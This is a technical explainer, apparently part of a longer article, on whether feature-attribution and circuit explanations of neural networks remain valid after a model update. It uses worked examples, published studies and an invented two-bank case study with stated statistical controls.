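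A model f with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let t be an applicant's income, rescaled so that this applicant has t = 1 and the baseline is t = 0. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), the model's output for this applicant minus its output at the baseline.

| Model | Output | Attribution at t = 1 | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | t | 1 | Raises the output |
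| Q | 4t up to t = 0.5, then 3 − 2t | 1 | Lowers the output |
| R | 3 − 2t | −2 | Lowers the output |

P and Q have the same attribution, but a small pay rise has opposite effects under them. An update from P to Q would therefore make a change that matters to this applicant but doesn't show in the attribution. Q and R are identical for every income above 0.5, yet their attributions have opposite signs, so replacing Q with R would reverse the attribution's sign even though the applicant would notice no difference.

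According to the theorem, a user who tries to distinguish two such local behaviours from the attribution alone can't be sure of doing better than a coin flip. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that bend outside that range, as Q does. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

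This is a worst case over all the models an architecture could represent, and ordinary training might never produce Q. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice by training ten networks per dataset and comparing the attributions with the measured effects of changing one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did on images. The image result may be partly due to using single pixels as features, since one pixel rarely affects the output much.

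One could also reply, correctly, that 1 is the right attribution for both P and Q, because both outputs are 1 higher than at the baseline. The theorem shows that one common use of the attributions is unsafe, not that the attributions are false. Gradients are reliable for very small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and querying the model repeatedly.

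*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, where "complete" here means that it puts every pair of features in order. For example, a faithful ranking puts a first for the model 2a + b and b first for the model a + 2b, while a stable ranking uses the same order for both. The conflict can be avoided by calling a and b tied, which gives up completeness, or by letting the order change with the model, which gives up stability. The proof requires only that equally good models with different rankings exist, so it doesn't show how often retraining will produce them.

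### Several circuits for one behaviour

Mechanistic explanations have a similar problem. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1, and a network should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1, a task called XOR. It has four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), h₃ = max(0, a − b), h₄ = max(0, b − a)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄, and the network answers yes when this is above 0.5.

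| a, b | h₁ − 2h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two units alone give all the right answers, and so do the last two. The first pair checks for at least one input but not both. The second pair checks for a without b, or b without a. The two circuits produce the same behaviour with different algorithms and no shared units.

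Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for multiple valid explanations of the same behavior in trained networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. In one network with two hidden layers of three units, they found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those units' activations with ones from a run on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network.

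These results come from tiny networks, so they don't show how many rival explanations would fit a language model. A larger network contains more possible circuits, but testing it on more varied inputs could also rule out more of them.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique at all. On a pragmatic view, it only has to support predictions or control over the model. Those who want uniqueness could adopt stricter criteria, and a third option is to require several complementary kinds of evidence. The pragmatic view is enough for an engineer who edits a circuit and confirms that the fault is gone. But a claim that an update changed the mechanism needs more support, because the new version's circuit may already have worked in the old version. If the versions share an architecture, each version's circuit is worth testing in the other first.

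### When the test changes with the model

A proxy can also give different scores to equally accurate explanations when the models differ in size. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the log-odds in both a small and a large model, and the explanation correctly ranks it first in both. The total log-odds are 2 in the small model and 6 in the large one. Deleting the feature lowers the small model's probability from 0.88 to 0.27, but the large model's only from 0.998 to 0.953. Comprehensiveness, which measures this drop, is therefore 0.61 for the small model and 0.045 for the large one.

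Infidelity also depends on the scale of a model's outputs. If a new version's outputs are all twice as large and its attributions double with them, infidelity quadruples. Dividing infidelity by the average squared change in output removes this effect.

For deletion tests, one can compute, for each model, the scores of a random ranking and of the best ranking found, and report where the explanation's score falls between them. In the example, if no other feature has a larger effect, both explanations score at the top of their own model's range. This doesn't solve every problem, since a model trained on more varied data may also be less affected by missing words.

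There is little direct evidence on how much these effects matter across model sizes. In LATEC, the average disagreement between metrics on images was similar for the three architectures tested. That is mildly reassuring, but the study compared architectures, not sizes, and individual metrics could have changed even though the average stayed steady.

Closed models limit the choice of tests further. Without access to weights and activations, an outsider can't compute integrated gradients, search for circuits or run randomised-weight controls. They can still run deletion tests and measure infidelity through an API that returns probabilities. If the API returns only answers, they can see whether a deletion changes the answer, but not how much it changes the probability. In the example above, the deletion would change only the small model's answer, so the feature would seem to matter only in that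 model.

A tester also can't easily tell from queries alone how good an explanation could have been. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) give the example of a loan approval explained by high income and low debt. The explanation's relevance error is the share of applicants with the same two characteristics who would get a different decision. A tester can estimate this error by sampling, but Koriche and colleagues show that finding the linear explanation with the lowest error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, which makes an exact solution impractical.

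They therefore minimise an easier quantity, the fidelity error, which measures how far a linear explanation's predictions are from the model's outputs on random inputs. The relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times as large, where k is the maximum number of features and σ is how tightly the random inputs cluster around the one explained. With five features, this factor is 1.9 for σ = 2 and 32 for σ = 0 (uniform sampling). A fidelity error of 2% therefore guarantees a relevance error below 4% when σ = 2, but the bound is only 64% when σ = 0.

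### Partial ways out

Researchers can know part of the correct explanation in advance if they plant a shortcut in the data. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel used clothing images in which a coloured square, the background or a tint over the whole image matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, so they checked. As the match became stronger, accuracy rose on images with the same pattern and fell on images with random shortcuts. They also tested the networks on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut.

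The same approach could calibrate a comparison of model sizes. A team could plant the same shortcut in both models' training data and confirm that both rely on it to a similar degree. If a test then detects the shortcut in the small model's explanations but not in the large model's, either the explainer or the test works differently at the larger size. However, a coloured square is much simpler than most of what networks learn. Even if the team knows that the square matters, it still doesn't know the right attribution for every other pixel. And if the shortcut is a tint over the whole image, a heat map has no region to single out.

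Researchers can also write down what an explanation predicts and then intervene to check it, as simulatability tests do for self-explanations. The most useful predictions are those that could prove the explanation wrong. Someone who had found only h₁ and h₂ in the XOR network would predict that it never answers yes once h₁ is switched off. But all four answers stay correct because h₃ and h₄ still work, so h₁ and h₂ can't be the whole explanation.

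For attributions, a team can vary the features directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Trying 20 values for each of 10 features takes 200 queries, but trying every combination of those values for each pair of features takes 18,000. Attributions can still help by suggesting which features to try first.

Agreement between tests is useful evidence only if the tests have different flaws. LATEC's three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly on images, and they rated Grad-CAM and attention maps as more complex than maps of scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues find this rating counter-intuitive and suspect it arises because all three metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore whether important pixels lie together. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) notes that researchers know very little about how much metrics of the same family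 duplicate one another.

If two tests each pass a wrong explanation 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will pass it 4% of the time. If they have the same flaw, both can still pass it 20% of the time. A deletion test and a planted shortcut therefore make a better pair than two deletion tests, since a deletion test can mislead because its inputs are unfamiliar to the model, and a planted shortcut can mislead because it is simple. If an explanation fails only the deletion test, the tester can replace the deleted values with values from similar real inputs to check whether unfamiliar inputs caused the failure.

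## A worked check of one model update

Two invented banks each use a neural network to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default, based on 40 inputs. Each has retrained its network on newer data and wants to know whether the explanations on file still hold. All the numbers for the two banks are made up:

| Measurement | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between old and new versions | 0.62 | 0.40 |
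| Agreement between retrainings of one version | 0.65 (range 0.58 to 0.71) | 0.65 (range 0.58 to 0.71) |
| Agreement with randomised-weight models | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Shift in output, top five inputs removed (each version) | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Shift in output, five random inputs removed (each version) | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Shift in new version, old explanation's top five removed | 0.20 | 0.15 |

### Claim, inputs and score

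Both banks test the claim that, for applicants who get the same decision from both versions, the new version relies on the same inputs as the old one. The claim concerns how much each input matters, regardless of direction, so they rank the inputs by absolute SHAP attribution and compare the rankings using Spearman correlation. They also decide in advance to count the explanations as unchanged if the correlation is no more than 0.10 below the noise floor. Without such a limit, a bank with little data could call almost any update unchanged because the difference would not be statistically significant.

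The result can depend on the choice of score. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on models trained on a loan dataset and counted how often two runs differed by more than a reference threshold. Practically no pairs of runs did when the difference was measured by straight-line distance between the attributions, but between 10% and 65% did when it was measured by overlap of the top three features, depending on the model and the sampling method.

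Each bank sets aside 2,000 past applications that neither version was trained on. It also keeps the background rows fixed. These are the stored applications from which SHAP fills in missing features. Summarising them as a few cluster averages makes reruns agree better, but it can change what SHAP measures. For a decision tree on the same loan data, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features from smaller backgrounds with those from the full background. The two sets of features differed by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons with cluster averages and 6% with randomly sampled rows.

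### Keeping the shared decisions

The bank trains each version five times, counting the deployed model as one of the five. It keeps the 1,640 applications on which all ten models give the same decision. Of the other 360, the two deployed versions disagree on 130. They agree on the remaining 230, but at least one retrained model gives a different decision.

This filter leaves out the people the update affects most. An applicant the old version accepted and the new one rejects needs a new explanation whatever the comparison shows. The filter also removes many borderline cases and may remove more of one group than another, so the banks report who was excluded. For the applications they keep, the two versions' probabilities fall on the same side of the cut-off but can still be quite different.

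A filter that also requires correct answers removes the mistakes both versions make, but it can also raise agreement. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the prompts that both language models answered correctly, about 72% of the total, median agreement on attributions (r²) rose from 0.451 to 0.586. A report that gives a filtered score should therefore include the unfiltered score as well.

### Noise floor and comparison

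Pairs of runs of the same version agree at 0.65 on average. When the banks rerun SHAP on one fixed model, the explanations agree at 0.93, so most of the noise comes from training. But Hwang and colleagues found that the explainer's randomness generally mattered more on large datasets and the training seed more on small ones.

The old–new pairs average 0.62 in Case A, only 0.03 below the noise floor. In Case B they average 0.40, 0.25 below the noise floor and lower than any same-version pair. The update appears to have changed nothing in Case A and a lot in Case B. Neither result shows yet whether the explanations are informative about the models.

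### Controls for weak explanations

The banks replace the old version's weights with random numbers, using five seeds, and explain the same applications. In Case A, the agreement between these explanations and the trained model's is 0.55. The agreement between the two versions' explanations is 0.62, so most of it doesn't depend on anything the models learned. In Case B, the agreement between the randomized and trained models' explanations is only 0.05.

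*GNN-VIEW* (2026) uses a similar design for a weather model, also with five seeds. It adds the agreement among the randomised models as a reference, and the trained model always agreed with them less than they agreed with each other. This is a useful minimum requirement, but Case A could meet it even if the trained and randomised models' explanations were mostly alike. For example, if Case A's randomised models agreed with each other at 0.58, the trained model's agreement with them, 0.55, would be lower.

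The control must use the same score as the comparison. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests explanations of a medical-image network. After full randomisation, one kind of heat map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap of its top 10% of image patches fell to 0.109, about what chance would give. A team that compared versions by cosine similarity would need a score above 0.963 for the result to be informative.

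The choice of layers to randomise in the control also matters. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network, and the maps from one explainer, SplitLRP, hardly changed (a rank correlation of about 1.00). If an update retrained only those layers, SplitLRP would probably show no change, whatever the update did. The safest control therefore includes a run that randomises only the layers the update changed.

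Decision trees have no weights to randomise in this way, so a team can instead shuffle the training labels and retrain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this second check and calls both checks necessary but not sufficient, which is why the banks also test faithfulness.

### Removing the top inputs

The bank replaces each explanation's top five inputs with values from similar applicants and measures how far the predicted probability moves. In Case A it moves by 0.21, compared with 0.19 for five random inputs. This could mean that the explanation is poor, or that the model relies on all 40 inputs about equally and no list of five could do much better. To tell which, the bank searches for the most influential five by adding one input at a time, which takes 190 trials per applicant. The set it finds moves the probability by 0.40, so a much better list was possible, and SHAP's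 list achieved little of the possible gain over random inputs.

In Case B, on both versions, removing the top five inputs moves the probability by 0.35, and removing random inputs moves it by 0.08. Real explanations can do about this well. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), removing the top five SHAP features moved the predicted probabilities of six models by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for random features. The study concludes that its models' explanations disagree because the models really differ. The test doesn't fully support this, because an explainer could identify a few important features correctly and still order the rest mostly by noise.

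Testing one version's explanation on the other is more direct. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that when two models have different top features, each should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. The Case B bank applies this rule to each version's top five features. Removing the old explanation's top five changes the old version's output by 0.35 but the new version's by only 0.15. Removing the new explanation's top five changes the new version's output by 0.35 and the old version's by 0.16.

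Some of this loss would occur without any update, since retrained models also differ from each other. To measure that part, the bank takes an explanation from another retraining of the *new* version and tests it on the deployed one, which gives 0.28. The fall from 0.35 to 0.28 is ordinary retraining noise, and the further fall to 0.15 is evidence that the update changed the model. The old explanations still score higher than random inputs, but not by enough to describe the new version's decisions.

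In Case A, the old explanation's top five inputs move the new version's output by 0.20, which is 95% as much as the new explanation's top five do. Without a comparison to random inputs, this would look like excellent transfer.

### Second explainer and intervals

Both banks repeat the procedure with integrated gradients and measure a new noise floor. In Case A, the top five inputs now move the probability by 0.22, still close to the 0.19 for random inputs, so switching explainers wouldn't help. In Case B, agreement is 0.72 between retrainings and 0.49 between the two versions, a gap of 0.23, which is close to the 0.25 found with SHAP. If the second explainer had shown no gap, the bank could have claimed a change only in its SHAP explanations.

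The intervals have to account for chance both in which applications the bank sampled and in how each training run turned out. Chlenski and colleagues resampled whole prompts 1,000 times, which keeps removals from the same prompt together. The bank resamples applications in the same way to account for the sampling. To account for differences between training runs, it also resamples the runs, leaving out any pair that matches a run with its own copy.

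| 95% interval | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap below the noise floor | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.08) | 0.25 (0.18 to 0.32) |
| Advantage of top five over random inputs | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |

These intervals are rough because each version had only five runs. In Case A, the whole interval for the gap is below the limit of 0.10, so the explanations are stable. They are also weak, since the upper end of the interval for their advantage over random inputs is 0.04, about a fifth of the 0.21 that the search achieved. In Case B, the explanations are informative but have changed, so the bank must regenerate them.

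### What each step protects against

| Step skipped | Possible mistake in Case A | Possible mistake in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the score | Choosing one that makes weak explanations look good | Choosing one that hides the change |
| Filtering | Taking changed decisions for changed explanations | Blaming the drop to 0.40 on changed decisions |
| Noise floor | Reading 0.62 as a large change | Dismissing 0.40 as normal for retraining |
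| Randomised weights | Taking 0.62 as evidence of shared reliance | None, but the evidence is thinner |
| Removing inputs | Blaming the 0.55 on a harmless quirk of the ranking | Missing that a poor explainer could cause the same drop |
| Old explanation on new version | None | Keeping the old explanations because they were faithful to the old version |
| Second explainer | Switching explainers in the hope of a better result | Claiming a change in the model that only SHAP shows |
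| Intervals | Treating 0.21 against 0.19 as a success | Mistaking a few odd training runs for an effect of the update |

Automatic rules for approving updates can lead to the Case A mistake. Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as safe if, among other conditions, the overlap of the top ten features is above 0.9. An explainer that always returns the same list would meet this condition every time, so the controls should be run first.

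### What to archive

A bank can repeat this check at the next update only if it keeps enough of the current version:

- the trained weights of the deployed model and its retrainings, with the training data, script and seeds;
- the test applications, the code that prepares them and each model's full outputs;
- every attribution, not just the average scores;
- the explainer's version and settings, including the background rows, baseline and number of samples;
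- the replacement values for the removal test, and the versions of all software packages.

Saving the explainer's seed isn't enough to guarantee the same explanation later. Hwang and colleagues found that one of the seeds in their SHAP software had no effect in the setting they used. Hemmat and Fatemi tested their comparison by using identical models as the old and new versions and checking that it reported almost no difference. A bank can run a similar check years later by explaining the archived model again and comparing the result with the stored attributions. If they differ by more than the explainer's own noise, the software has probably changed.

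For medical devices, Elangovan and Ting also want the change control plans sent to regulators to name the explanation method. They want developers to carry out a new validation if they replace that method.

### Models of different sizes

If the new version is also larger, the bank needs a separate noise floor for each size. If retraining the large model costs too much, the bank can still say that these two models' explanations differ, but not that size is the reason. The filter will also remove more cases if the small model makes more mistakes, leaving mainly easy ones. The shifts from removing inputs aren't comparable across sizes, so the bank compares each shift with the shifts from removing random inputs and from removing the best set found on the same model.

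Language models of different sizes or families may split text into different tokens. Removing whole sentences, as Chlenski and colleagues did, gives every model the same units.

### When only an API is available

An outsider can't retrain a hosted model or randomise its weights. Repeated calls measure the noise in the service but not in training, so the result applies only to the models as served on those dates. Instead of randomising weights, an outsider can shuffle the attributions to see how much agreement comes from a sentence's role and position alone.

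Providers can change a hosted model without renaming it, so an outsider also has to save every attribution with its date. Once a provider withdraws a version, outsiders can no longer generate explanations from it.

APIs that return probabilities usually list only the most likely tokens. If a model gives "true" nearly all the probability, "false" may not be listed. When Chlenski and colleagues filled such gaps with extreme values, median agreement between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. For GPT-4.1, the 15% of values they had filled in accounted for 81% of the variance. They therefore left these cases out of the main analysis, although this removes the model's most confident answers. A report of the check should state what share of values was missing.

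### Results and permitted claims

| Result | Permitted claim, for this explainer and score |
|---|---|
| Agreement near the noise floor, but explanations barely beat random inputs (Case A) | The explanations are stable. They don't show what either version relies on. |
| Agreement near the noise floor and far above the control; explanations clearly beat random inputs | On shared decisions, the versions rely on largely the same inputs. |
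| Agreement below the noise floor; each explanation works much better on its own version (Case B) | The versions rely on different inputs, and the old explanations need replacing. |
| Agreement below the noise floor, but explanations barely beat random inputs | The explanations changed. Whether the model's reliance changed is unknown. |
| No retrainings available | These two models' explanations differ by this much. The cause is unknown. |
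| API access only | On these dates, these inputs affected the two models' answers to this extent. |
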